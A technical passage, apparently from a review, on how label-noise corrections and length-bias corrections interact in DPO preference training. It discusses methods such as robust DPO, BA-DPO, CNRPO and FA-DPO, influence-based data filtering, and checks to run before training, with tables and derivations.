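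A practitioner could run the missing experiment with one fix of each kind, for example label smoothing, a larger beta and R-DPO. The eight on/off combinations, with three seeds each, take 24 training runs. The interaction between label smoothing and R-DPO can then be estimated twice, with and without the larger beta. The average of the two estimates is the ordinary two-way interaction, and their difference is the three-way interaction, which measures how much the larger beta changes the way the other two fixes combine.

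Each estimate uses all 24 runs. If repeated runs of one configuration have a standard deviation of $s$, the averaged two-way interaction has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/3}\,s$, or about $0.8s$, compared with $2s$ for a single two-by-two design with one seed. The three-way interaction has a standard error of about $1.6s$, so only a large one would be detectable.

For a small model, 24 runs would cost only about $430. In Li's experiments, a DPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA took about 6 hours on one H100 processor, at roughly $3 an hour, so 24 runs would take 144 hours. Li trained on short answers to mathematics problems; longer answers or more pairs would cost more. The estimate also excludes evaluation and creating the preference pairs. Trying three values of beta around each configuration's starting value, with three seeds for each, would triple the total to 72 runs and about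 $1,300.

Running only some of the combinations saves money, but it makes some effects impossible to separate. The coding-agent study ran 8 of the 16 combinations of its four components as its core design. This kept the effect of each component separate from the two-way interactions, but left those interactions mixed with one another in pairs. With three fixes, the corresponding half consists of the three models with a single fix and the one with all three. The apparent effect of the length fix would then include the interaction between the noise fix and the larger beta, and running more seeds would not separate them.

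## Label errors that favour longer answers

Anyone planning to combine fixes should first find out what kind of label errors the data contains, because two datasets that each have 20% wrong labels can need quite different treatment. Label smoothing and robust DPO both assume random label flips, but annotators who favour length mislabel pairs mostly when the shorter answer is better.

### How each kind of error changes what DPO learns

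Suppose many annotators vote on one pair and a share $q$ of them picks the longer answer. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the margin at which DPO's loss on that pair is lowest. Counting the margin as the longer answer's score minus the shorter one's, it is

$$m^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

DPO therefore learns the log-odds of the votes, whatever produced them.

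Suppose the shorter of two answers is somewhat better, and careful annotators would pick the longer one only 38% of the time, which gives log-odds of −0.5. If 20% of the votes flip at random, the longer answer's share rises to 43% and the log-odds move to −0.3, so the preference is weaker but still favours the shorter answer. If no votes flip but every annotator adds a bonus of 1 to the hidden reward of the longer answer, the log-odds become +0.5 and 62% of the votes go to the longer, worse answer.

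The noise corrections allow only for random flips. Suppose the longer answer wins a share $q$ of the votes and the assumed flip rate is $\varepsilon$. Averaging the robust DPO loss over the votes gives a target share of $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for the longer answer, and label smoothing gives $(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon(1-q)$. In MultiPref, a public set of human comparisons that *BA-DPO* analyses, the longer answer won 73% of the votes when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the target would be 88% under robust DPO and 64% under label smoothing. The 88% is right if random flips have made a real preference for the longer answers look weaker, but if length bias has inflated the 73%, robust DPO magnifies the bias.

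*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) shows a similar failure with deliberate errors. A noise-corrected version of DPO did well when labels flipped at random but lost that advantage when an attacker chose which labels to flip, because the correction assumes that errors cancel out on average. Annotators who like long answers also make errors that break this assumption, though not deliberately.

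Some non-random label errors are less harmful. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates annotators who err more often when two answers are close in quality. These errors also depend on the answers, but they don't consistently favour one kind of answer, and they fall on pairs where a wrong label does little harm.

Length bias can hide harm. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that, in medical comparisons, winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones but tended to score worse on the safety-critical parts of a separate rubric.

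### A test with length-biased labels

Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, tested the standard noise corrections on labels that favour length, alongside a method of their own called CNRPO (content-aware noise-resilient preference optimization). They model the observed preferences as a mixture:

$$p^{\text{obs}} = \Big(1-\sum_i \varepsilon_i\Big)\,p^* + \sum_i \varepsilon_i\, p_i^{b}$$

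Here $p^*$ is the true preference, $p_i^b$ is the preference of someone who judges only by bias $i$ (such as length), and $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of the data labelled that way. $\varepsilon_i$ can be higher than the flip rate, the share of labels that are wrong, because a label based on bias can still be correct. If length alone decides 30% of the labels and the longer answer is better in half of those pairs, only 15% of the labels are wrong.

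CNRPO needs a small auxiliary dataset for each bias, in which that bias is much stronger than in the main data. Training then has two stages. In the first, the model trains on the auxiliary pairs with a trigger added to each prompt, a fixed phrase that comes to switch the biased behaviour on. With the length trigger present the model writes long answers, and without it the model should behave normally. (Attackers use the same technique to plant hidden behaviour in models.) The second stage trains on the main data with the loss

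$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CNRPO}} = \ell\big(\gamma\, h_\pi(x) - \beta\, h_{\text{ref}}(x) + \alpha\, h_\pi(x+t)\big)$$

where $h$ is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and $x+t$ is the prompt with the trigger. The last term works like the length term in R-DPO: it weakens the push when the triggered model also favours the chosen answer, since bias can then explain part of the label. R-DPO counts tokens for this purpose, whereas CNRPO uses a learned picture of the bias, which also lets it handle biases that nobody can count.

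For the length test, Afzali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons scored by GPT-4. To create biased labels, they took the pairs with the largest differences in length and marked the longer answer as chosen. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those the model gave before preference training.

| Method | Win rate, 30% biased | Tokens, 30% biased | Win rate, 50% biased | Tokens, 50% biased |
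|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.17% | 407 | 35.47% | 418 |
| IPO (a squared loss with a finite target margin) | 45.17% | 372 | 43.25% | 426 |
| Robust DPO | 56.97% | 450 | 58.33% | 472 |
| Label smoothing | 33.54% | 366 | 29.41% | 361 |
| CNRPO | 48.92% | 363 | 46.15% | 352 |

Robust DPO's win rate was about 21 points higher than DPO's at 30% and 23 points higher at 50%, and it wrote the longest answers at both levels. At 50%, 74% of its answers were longer than the starting model's, compared with 61% for DPO. Label smoothing shortened the answers and won less often. These changes in length fit the target shares above, since robust DPO strengthens whichever preference the votes favour and label smoothing weakens it. So in this test, the noise correction with the higher win rate made the length problem worse. CNRPO kept answers short and beat DPO, but its win rate was lower than robust DPO's.

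The evaluation used only 150 prompts, so the standard error is about 4 points for each win rate and about 5.6 for the difference between two of them. Robust DPO's gain over DPO is well outside that range, but label smoothing's loss of 2.6 points at 30% is within it. DPO also lost to its own starting model in nearly two thirds of the comparisons, which suggests the training recipe had other problems and left unusual room for improvement.

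GPT-4, the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five criteria, including conciseness, so the win rate already contains a small explicit penalty for length. Robust DPO won despite that penalty. Its answers may have been better, or their extra detail may have raised their scores on the other four criteria. A length-controlled win rate would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The label-smoothing row is also in doubt. The paper's appendix prints that loss with its two weights swapped, which would train the model mostly towards the rejected answers. If the code did the same, the low win rates don't measure how well label smoothing works. A misprint seems more likely, because label smoothing gave almost the same results as DPO in the next experiment, which should not happen if the training were reversed.

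In that experiment, Afzali and colleagues added two kinds of biased data, each equal to 10% of the original set, to Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. One consisted of comparisons about harmful requests with the labels flipped, and the other of pairs whose chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one. A reward model scored how harmful the trained models' answers were, with lower scores being better.

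| Method | Tokens | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 380 | 2.60 |
| IPO | 358 | 2.50 |
| Robust DPO | 396 | 2.49 |
| Label smoothing | 389 | 2.62 |
| CNRPO | 324 | 2.21 |

CNRPO did best on both measures. Robust DPO again lengthened the answers, and this time label smoothing did too, so label smoothing does not reliably shorten them. The paper gives no win rates for this test, so it is unclear whether CNRPO's shorter answers were also better. The added long answers were not necessarily mislabelled. They came from the ordinary data, and selecting them made length a better predictor of the label without changing any label.

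CNRPO also had an advantage over the other methods because it used auxiliary data in which each bias was concentrated. Someone working with real annotations would have to build such a dataset, which requires knowing the bias beforehand.

### A bias that every annotator shares

BA-DPO (bias-adjusted DPO) needs less preparation. The user declares an attribute that a program can read from the answers, such as being the longer of the two, and each annotator $k$ gets one parameter $\theta_k$ for how much they favour it. The loss is

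$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = \ell\big(m + \theta_k\,\Delta\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is 1 if only the chosen answer has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. Training fits the $\theta_k$ together with the policy. If the dataset doesn't record who gave which label, a pooled version uses a single $\theta$ for everyone.

In the ice pair from earlier, the margin is 0.2 and the chosen answer is four times as long as the rejected one. A $\theta$ of 0.8 raises the margin inside the loss to 1.0 and cuts the weight of the update from 0.45 to 0.27. If the annotator had picked the short answer at the same margin, the weight would have risen to 0.65, because choosing a short answer despite a bias towards long ones is stronger evidence of quality.

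#### Why votes alone cannot settle the matter

*BA-DPO* proves, as its central result, that annotators' votes do not determine how much of a shared preference is bias. Suppose two annotators compare many answers with longer versions of them, and their log-odds of choosing the longer version are 1.5 and 0.5. If the extra words are worthless, the annotators' biases are 1.5 and 0.5. If the extra words are worth 1, the first annotator overrates length by 0.5 and the second underrates it by 0.5.

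Both accounts predict the same votes. More generally, adding any constant $c$ to the reward of every answer with the attribute and subtracting $c$ from every $\theta_k$ leaves the probability of each vote unchanged, because only the sum of the two affects it. The votes determine the differences between annotators' biases, provided that shared comparisons link all the annotators, directly or through others, but they can't determine the average bias, however many one collects.

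BA-DPO must still assign the shared preference to either the bias parameters or the policy. Every $\theta$ starts at zero, and the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The bias parameters learn at a rate of 0.01, compared with 0.0000005 for the weights of a fully fine-tuned model, so they take up the shared preference before the policy does. A user who declares an attribute has in effect decided that a shared preference for it counts as bias. The outcome therefore depends on the training settings as well as the data. In one check on a small model, BA-DPO removed 93% of a planted bias, but only 72% when the policy's learning rate was quadrupled. For a second planted bias, the share removed fell from 84% to 55%.

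#### Results with real annotators

MultiPref records who gave each label, which few public datasets do. After dropping ties it has 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators on 10,461 comparisons. The experiments compared BA-DPO with three other methods:

- **R-DPO** subtracts a price per token, set here at 0.005. At the published strength of 0.02, answers collapsed to 138 tokens.
- **SamPO**, the method of *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, samples tokens from the longer answer so that both answers contribute equally many terms to the margin.
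- **Group-DRO** gives more weight to the annotators whose labels the policy fits worst.

The experimenters tested whether a policy had learned the bias by using its margins to predict held-out votes. They subtracted its accuracy on pairs of similar length from its accuracy on pairs with clearly different lengths. A large positive gap means the policy predicts votes much better when length indicates which response won. The table gives the gap in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

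| Method | Tokens, 0.5B model | Gap, 0.5B model | Tokens, 8B model | Gap, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| BA-DPO, per annotator | 335 | 0.1 | 347 | 4.6 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 12.2 | 381 | 9.7 |

R-DPO looks best by answer length, removing 77% to 89% of the tokens that DPO had added, but its gap is negative at both model sizes, by much more than the variation between seeds. In a separate run of the small model, the policy had come to favour the shorter answer. On pairs with a clear length difference, R-DPO's margins agreed with only 47% of the votes, while always picking the longer answer would have agreed with about 73%.

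This is probably because the penalty was too strong, not because of R-DPO's design. At 0.005 per token, an extra 160 tokens subtracts 0.8, about what BA-DPO's pooled parameter learned to subtract on the small model for any marked difference in length. R-DPO subtracts more when the answers differ by more than 160 tokens, and these experiments included no weaker setting. A practitioner who tunes the penalty only until answers return to their original length could easily make it too strong in the same way.

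The other two methods fail because neither addresses this kind of error. SamPO corrects for the number of tokens in the sum but does not change the labels, so a policy can still learn that annotators like long answers. Group-DRO relies on disagreement between annotators, so it misses a bias they all share.

Aiming for a gap of zero assumes that a good policy should predict votes equally well on both kinds of pair, but some positive gap may be correct if longer answers are sometimes really better. The underlying accuracies are also low. The small DPO model predicted 52% of the votes on pairs of similar length, barely above chance, and 64% on pairs with a marked difference. Most of what it had learned about these annotators was how length affected their votes, and after BA-DPO removed that, it predicted about 52% on both kinds of pair.

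#### Declaring one bias out of two

Real annotators usually have more than one bias. To test this, the experimenters signed UltraFeedback answers with first names suggesting a woman or a man and a Black or a white person. Sixty simulated annotators then voted with planted biases towards woman-coded and Black-coded names, so the true biases were known. The reference model used woman-coded names about half the time and Black-coded names about half the time.

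| Training | Probability of a woman-coded name | Probability of a Black-coded name |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BA-DPO, both attributes declared | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| BA-DPO, only the gender attribute declared | 0.84 | 0.99 |

With only gender declared, BA-DPO left the other bias untouched, as expected, but it also removed just 28% of the gender shift, compared with 89% when both attributes were declared. Many names carry both attributes, and the undeclared bias led the policy to concentrate its signatures on the names of Black women, which also raised the share of woman-coded names. The one-attribute result comes from a single seed, though the drop from 89% to 28% is far larger than the variation between seeds in the other runs.

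The same could happen with length wherever longer answers also tend to have another feature that annotators like, such as lists or headings. In MultiPref, answers with Markdown formatting beat answers without it about as decisively as longer answers beat shorter ones.

### Errors that vary from pair to pair

BA-DPO describes who is biased and towards what. A different approach estimates how likely each individual label is to be wrong. In flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose, annotators first judge according to their true preference and something then flips the label with probability $\varepsilon_x$, which differs between pairs. A logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon_x$ from the average length of the two answers, the size of the length difference, and similar measures of the policy's log-probabilities and rewards. With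 $p = \sigma(m)$ for the probability that the policy gives to the label, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\big]$$

Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy. On the ice pair, the push towards the longer answer has a weight of 0.37 when the estimated flip probability is 0.1. The weight is zero at a probability of 0.5 and −0.32 at 0.8, where training pushes towards the short answer instead.

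FA-DPO can reverse the right pairs only if its features show where the errors are, and they don't for length bias. The regression's inputs include how much two answers differ in length but not which one won. It can learn that errors are common when one answer is much longer, but it must assign the same flip probability whether the annotator chose the long answer or the short one. For a group of similar pairs with flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ and vote share $q$, FA-DPO's best fit is $p = (q-\varepsilon_x)/(1-2\varepsilon_x)$, the same target as robust DPO. If $\varepsilon_x$ is below one half, FA-DPO would also strengthen a preference for length. Adding the winner as an input would let the regression represent the bias, but it would probably create the ambiguity that the BA-DPO proof describes, because the regression could then explain any preference for length as error.

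Xu and colleagues tested the method on label flips they simulated with a logistic model of the same kind. They flipped a pair's label if its computed flip probability exceeded 0.8. Their comparisons cover UltraFeedback and HH Golden, a dialogue dataset in which chosen answers are much better than rejected ones. The table gives win rates against the starting model for Pythia-1B, a small open model, with 20% and 40% of the labels flipped.

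| Method | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% | HH Golden, 20% | HH Golden, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.35% | 64.35% | 29.95% | 26.85% |
| Label smoothing | 66.05% | 67.05% | 62.30% | 49.05% |
| Robust DPO | 54.85% | 57.80% | 53.55% | 54.10% |
| FA-DPO | 66.90% | 69.80% | 82.85% | 78.60% |

FA-DPO's large lead on HH Golden shows how much a good model of the errors can help, but the test favoured it because the flips followed a rule that its regression could represent. On UltraFeedback without added flips, where the only errors came from the original labelling, FA-DPO predicted held-out preferences better than DPO (73.05% against 68.22%) but had practically the same win rate (66.85% against 67.00%). Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that FA-DPO recovers the true preference only if its model of the flips is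 correct.

On UltraFeedback, label smoothing beat plain DPO and robust DPO did worse than plain DPO, the reverse of how Afzali and colleagues ranked the two standard corrections. The order was the same for Llama-3.1-8B with 20% of labels flipped, where label smoothing reached 64.50%, plain DPO 62.90% and robust DPO 59.75%. The two studies differ in the model, the judge and the pattern of errors, so the cause is unclear. Some of the win rates are also hard to trust. Plain DPO's, for example, rose by 8 points on UltraFeedback when the share of flipped labels doubled. The evidence is too weak to choose robust DPO for length-biased data because of its 57% with Llama-2, or to rule it out because of the Pythia results.

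### Checks to run before training

Counting how often the longer answer wins takes minutes. The count should leave out pairs of nearly equal length, where length can hardly affect the judgement, and trying several cut-offs for the length ratio helps. In MultiPref, the log-odds for the longer answer were 0.91 when it had at least 1.25 times as many words as the other, 0.99 at 1.5 times and 1.05 at three times, so the cut-off made little difference. Comparing the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers is less informative, since Park and colleagues saw answers grow much longer under DPO even where those averages differed little.

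If the dataset records annotators, repeating the count for each one shows whether the preference is widespread. If a few people account for most of it, dropping or reweighting their labels may be enough, but a widely shared preference needs a correction for length itself. The average MultiPref annotator judged about 80 pairs with a marked length difference, which gives an individual rate a standard error of 5 percentage points, so only large differences between annotators are informative.

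Random error shows up when annotators judge the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and picked the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. If each judgment errs independently at the same rate, 68% agreement implies an error rate of 20%. Agreement was 73.9% where the participants had first called an answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, which implies error rates of about 15% and 29%. These figures could guide the choice of $\varepsilon$ for a noise correction, but they don't measure length bias, because someone who always picks the longer answer makes the same choice both times.

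A single vote per pair also isn't enough to identify which individual labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues calculate that even someone who knew a pair's true margin $m$, and thought a flip as likely as not, would have a $1/(1+e^{|m|})$ probability of misjudging whether the label had flipped, which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. This limits how much removing suspect pairs can help.

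Separating length bias from a real preference for detail requires information from outside the votes, such as an independent measure of quality based on a rubric or a check of correctness. If the longer answer still wins clearly more than half the time among pairs with equal quality scores, the excess is evidence of bias. A language model that is biased towards long answers is a poor choice of scorer.

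Another option is to build pairs whose correct order is known. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to compare them. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order about two thirds of the time. To test for length bias, one can pad an answer with repetition and ask annotators to choose between the original and the padded copy.

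| Check | Random flips only | Shared length bias | Longer answers really better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer's win rate | Near 50% if length is unrelated to quality | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| Same annotator judges the pair twice | Frequent disagreement | Agreement | Agreement |
| Win rates by annotator | All similar | Most above 50% | Most above 50% |
| Longer answer's win rate at equal quality scores | Near 50% | Above 50% | Near 50% |
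| Padded copy against the original | Original wins, less often than it should | Padded copy wins too often | Original wins |

Only the last two rows distinguish the bias from a real preference, and they need a modest amount of new work from annotators or graders. With 200 padded pairs, each judged once, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a 60% win rate for the padded copies would be hard to attribute to chance.

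## Filtering doubtful pairs and the effect on length

Because a single vote rarely shows whether a label is wrong, a filter has to rank pairs by an indirect score. Most such scores vary with answer length as well as label quality, so filtering can change how strongly DPO learns to prefer long answers.

### What the scores measure

The reward gap is a reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. A small or negative gap suggests that the label may be wrong, so the filter drops the pair. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data to score 4,000 answers, and found a strong correlation between reward and length. With such a reward model, pairs won by the longer answer get larger gaps, so the filter mostly drops pairs won by the shorter one. It would probably keep the mislabelled ice pair.

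The DPO implicit-reward gap needs no reward model. It compares two checkpoints of an already aligned model, one from before DPO and one from after, and computes the DPO margin for each pair. The log-ratios in the margin are sums over tokens. If DPO had changed the log-probability of every token by the same amount $d$, the gap would be

$$\beta\, d\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

which measures nothing but length. A positive $d$ favours longer winners and a negative $d$ favours shorter ones. Both can occur, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers and training can lower the probability of both.

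A filter can also use disagreement between several reward models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, label each pair for one aspect of quality, such as honesty, and ask whether reward models for the other aspects agree. Their score, preference divergence, is

$$\mathrm{PD} = -\sum_{k' \neq k}\big[r_{k'}(y_w) - r_{k'}(y_l)\big]$$

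where $k$ is the labelled aspect and each gap is first scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A negative value means that the other aspects support the label. But a liking for long answers that all the reward models share, as can happen in an ensemble, also counts as support.

Influence scores estimate how a training pair changes the loss on a small, trusted held-out set. For a pair with loss $\ell_i$, the influence is

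$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

where $L_{\text{val}}$ is the held-out loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would raise the held-out loss, so the filter drops it. Length enters through the held-out set. If shorter answers usually win there, a training pair that teaches the model to reward length will look harmful.

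Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) use this dependence on purpose in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favour the longer answer, then computed influence on 2,629 held-out pairs whose chosen answers were helpful and short. The influence scores identified the flipped labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detectors. In a separate check on the original labels, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled, so dropping all 100 would have removed 53 pairs whose labels they did not consider wrong.

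### An audit of influence-based selection

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much such scores can change the data. The audit started with 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The held-out target was 6,796 pairs on mathematics, science and coding, labelled by qualified annotators or automatic checks. Driss and colleagues ranked the training pairs with three methods and trained a small reward model on the top-ranked share.

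TracIn, the simplest method, multiplies a training pair's gradient by the held-out gradient at several points during training and adds up the results. Influence functions use the formula above, and TRAK applies a similar correction to compressed gradients. The table shows the percentage of retained pairs in which the shorter answer won, and the loss on separate test pairs from the target domain.

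| Selection | Shorter won, 10% kept | Shorter won, 90% kept | Test loss, 10% kept | Test loss, 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.6% | 41.7% | 1.739 | 0.643 |
| Influence functions | 57.2% | 41.3% | 1.764 | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 45.3% | 40.1% | 1.023 | 0.619 |
| Random | 39.9% | – | – | – |

The shorter answer won in 40.3% of pairs in the full pool, and TracIn doubled that share at 10% retention. It kept about 20% of the pairs in which the shorter answer won and 3% of the rest. (Lengths are in characters, but counting words gives nearly the same percentages.) With more than 15,000 pairs retained, sampling error is about 0.4 points, so even TRAK's shift is much too large to be explained by chance in which pairs were kept.

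Influence functions and TRAK may have shifted the data less because their correction gives less weight to gradient directions that many training pairs share. A preference for longer or shorter answers could well correspond to one of these directions.

At 90% retention the shifts almost disappear, partly because removing a tenth of this pool can't raise the share above 44.8%, however biased the score is. All three test losses were lower than the 0.663 that Driss and colleagues report for unfiltered training, so mild filtering helped.

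The losses at 10% retention are very high. A reward model that gave both answers the same score every time would have a loss of 0.693, so these models were often confidently wrong. The paper offers a possible explanation: a reward model can learn length as a shortcut, and then it loses heavily on pairs where the longer answer is better. (Its main text describes the retained data as skewed towards longer responses, but the counts in its appendix show the opposite.)

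However, Driss and colleagues caution that the audit does not show that the length shift caused the worse generalisation. Nor does it show that length caused the original votes. The losses also don't closely follow the size of the shifts. Influence functions shifted the data's length much less than TracIn but had a slightly higher loss, and TRAK shifted it by only 5 points but did worse than guessing. Repetition may have contributed, because each run repeated its retained pairs to fill the original number of training steps, which meant about ten passes at 10% retention. Each result also comes from a single seed.

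### Does correcting the score for length help?

Zhang and colleagues built 63,452 pairs from UltraFeedback, labelled each for one of four aspects, and ran DPO on the 30% with the most negative preference divergence. Without a length correction, this selection strongly favoured pairs whose chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one, as did a filter based on a single reward model.

Their correction is to train the reward models on a more even mix of long and short winning answers and to subtract a penalty $\rho$ for each extra token in the chosen answer. The next table shows how the penalty's strength affected a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

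| Training data | Penalty $\rho$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | – | 9.33% |
| Selected 30% | 0 | 11.70% |
| Selected 30% | 0.0001 | 13.07% |
| Selected 30% | 0.001 | 13.81% |
| Selected 30% | 0.01 | 12.77% |
| Selected 30% | 0.1 | 11.85% |

Selection without the penalty scored about 2 points lower but still beat training on all the data. A single difference of this size could be due to chance, though the steady rise and fall in scores across penalties makes that less likely. On HelpSteer, a smaller dataset, the penalty's benefit was at most 0.8 points and the results showed no clear peak.

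The penalty may also be weaker than it looks, because the printed formulas subtract it both in the loss that trains the reward models and in the final score. A flexible enough reward model could therefore learn to cancel it. Training the reward models without the penalty and subtracting it only from their scores would avoid this.

Direct comparisons by Qwen2-Max, which did not control for length, would have hidden the problem. With half the data retained, selection scored 1.27 without length correction and 1.22 with it, where 1 means parity with DPO on the overall labels. The corrected version stayed ahead on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2-Max's bias toward long answers.

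Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, got the opposite result when they normalised for length. They trained reward models on 10% subsets of Skywork, a set of 77,000 mostly synthetic comparisons. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs with a known better answer, was 75.9% when they selected pairs by the raw implicit-reward gap and 74.2% when they first divided each answer's reward by its length. Choosing the longest pairs gave 73.0%, and random selection 71.9%. With a benchmark of that size, the 1.7-point loss from normalisation is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it is better evidence that normalisation failed to help than that it did harm.

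An earlier experiment in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) supports the same conclusion. It used implicit-reward gaps to choose which pairs to send for labelling. Normalisation changed the ranking of pairs considerably, but models trained on the normalised selection won only 47.8% to 49.1% of comparisons against models trained on the unnormalised one.

Both findings can be true because the studies kept pairs from opposite ends of the ranking. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs on which the reward models clearly supported the label, and a bias towards length inflates that support for longer answers that won. Qi and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest gaps, reasoning that difficult pairs teach the model more. The same bias would exclude long winners from that selection. Yang and colleagues selected pairs before anyone had chosen the winners,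 so their filter could not sort pairs by whether the longer answer had won.

The Skywork data also had little bias toward longer answers to correct. Chosen answers averaged 2,057 tokens and rejected ones 2,337 before selection, compared with 2,198 and 2,506 after. Both averages rose by about 7%, and chosen answers remained about 12% shorter than rejected ones. Longer pairs don't by themselves teach a model to prefer the longer answer.

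The penalty offsets a preference that reward models have learned, while dividing by length only stops an answer from scoring higher because it has more tokens to sum. Even a per-token average can depend on length. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examined a filter for supervised training data that kept answers with high average log-probability per token. The selected answers averaged about 9,800 tokens, compared with 15,400 for the others, a difference the paper attributes to the length of individual reasoning steps.

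Keeping pairs with small gaps is risky when the purpose of filtering is to remove label noise. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so they first keep pairs where the scoring model prefers the rejected answer. A noise filter would drop those same pairs. Their method still beat random selection on Anthropic's dialogue data, by 70.5% to 68.0%, but they did not test it with added label errors.

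### Eight pairs filtered two ways

Suppose a filter must keep four of eight pairs. The longer answer won in pairs A to D and the shorter one in pairs E to H. The gaps below leave out beta, which does not affect the ranking.

| Pair | Tokens (chosen / rejected) | Log-ratio (chosen / rejected) | Raw gap | Per-token gap | Kept by raw gap | Kept by per-token gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 / 100 | 20 / 5 | 15 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
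| B | 300 / 100 | 24 / 12 | 12 | −0.04 | Yes | No |
| C | 200 / 100 | 16 / 6 | 10 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 150 / 100 | 6 / 9 | −3 | −0.05 | No | No |
| E | 100 / 200 | 14 / 8 | 6 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| F | 100 / 200 | 10 / 12 | −2 | 0.04 | No | Yes |
| G | 100 / 200 | 7 / 16 | −9 | −0.01 | No | No |
| H | 100 / 300 | 5 / 27 | −22 | −0.04 | No | No |

The longer answer won half of the original pairs. Filtering by the raw gap raises that share to 75%, while filtering by the per-token gap leaves it at 50%. The two filters give different results only for pairs B and F. In pair B, as in the ice pair, the shorter answer gained more per token (0.12 against 0.08), but the longer one gained more in total. Pair F shows the reverse.

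If the filter instead kept the four pairs with the smallest raw gaps, as difficulty-based selection does, the share of longer winners would fall to 25%. The example assumes that DPO raised the log-ratios. If it had lowered them, the raw gap would tend to favour shorter winners.

### Measuring and correcting the shift

A practitioner can check any filter for this problem without training a model:

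1. Before filtering, record how often the longer answer wins, leaving out pairs of nearly equal length, and the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers.
2. Repeat the measurements on the retained pairs. With 6,000 pairs the standard error of the share is about 0.6 points, so a shift of 2 points or more is unlikely to be chance.
3. If the share or the length gap has moved, match: group the pairs by which answer won and by the ratio of their lengths, and keep the same fraction of each group.
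4. If only the filtered data is available, reweight instead. Multiply each pair's loss by its group's share of the original data divided by its share of the retained data.

Matching needs to account for the length ratio between the two responses as well as whether the longer one won. In the example, keeping the two pairs with the largest raw gaps among longer winners and the two with the largest among shorter winners restores the 50% share of longer winners. But it still keeps pair B, whose high score comes from a threefold difference in length.

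Reweighting loses more statistical information when the shift is large. For TracIn at 10% retention, pairs won by the shorter answer would get a weight of 0.5 and the others a weight of about 3.1. The 15,558 retained pairs would then provide roughly as much information as 7,600 equally weighted ones. Neither method can restore a kind of pair that the filter removed completely.

Filtering should preserve the original share of pairs in which the longer answer wins, even if the original labels are biased towards length. Aiming for a 50% share would treat every extra win by a longer answer as an error, although *BA-DPO* notes that some are deserved. Preserving the original share leaves any bias to a separate length correction. A filter that removes many longer winners already makes part of that correction, so adding a length penalty tuned on the unfiltered data would correct too much. None of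 these filtering experiments trained a policy with a length-corrected loss, so the size of this effect is unknown.

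## Noise correction and length correction in one DPO loss

Noise corrections and length corrections both act on the margin, so much of their combined effect on a loss can be derived mathematically. Searches in late 2026 found only one study that tests a noise correction and a length correction in a two-by-two design, and none that adds a length penalty to a noise-corrected loss. The targets and weights derived below are therefore predictions that nobody has yet tested by training a model.

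### What the noise corrections do to one pair

On a single pair, label smoothing stops widening the margin at a target of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, while robust DPO has no target and keeps widening it. At a flip rate of 0.1, the smoothing target is 2.20, and the weight of robust DPO's push towards the chosen answer levels off at 0.125 as the margin grows. The table compares the two methods' weights.

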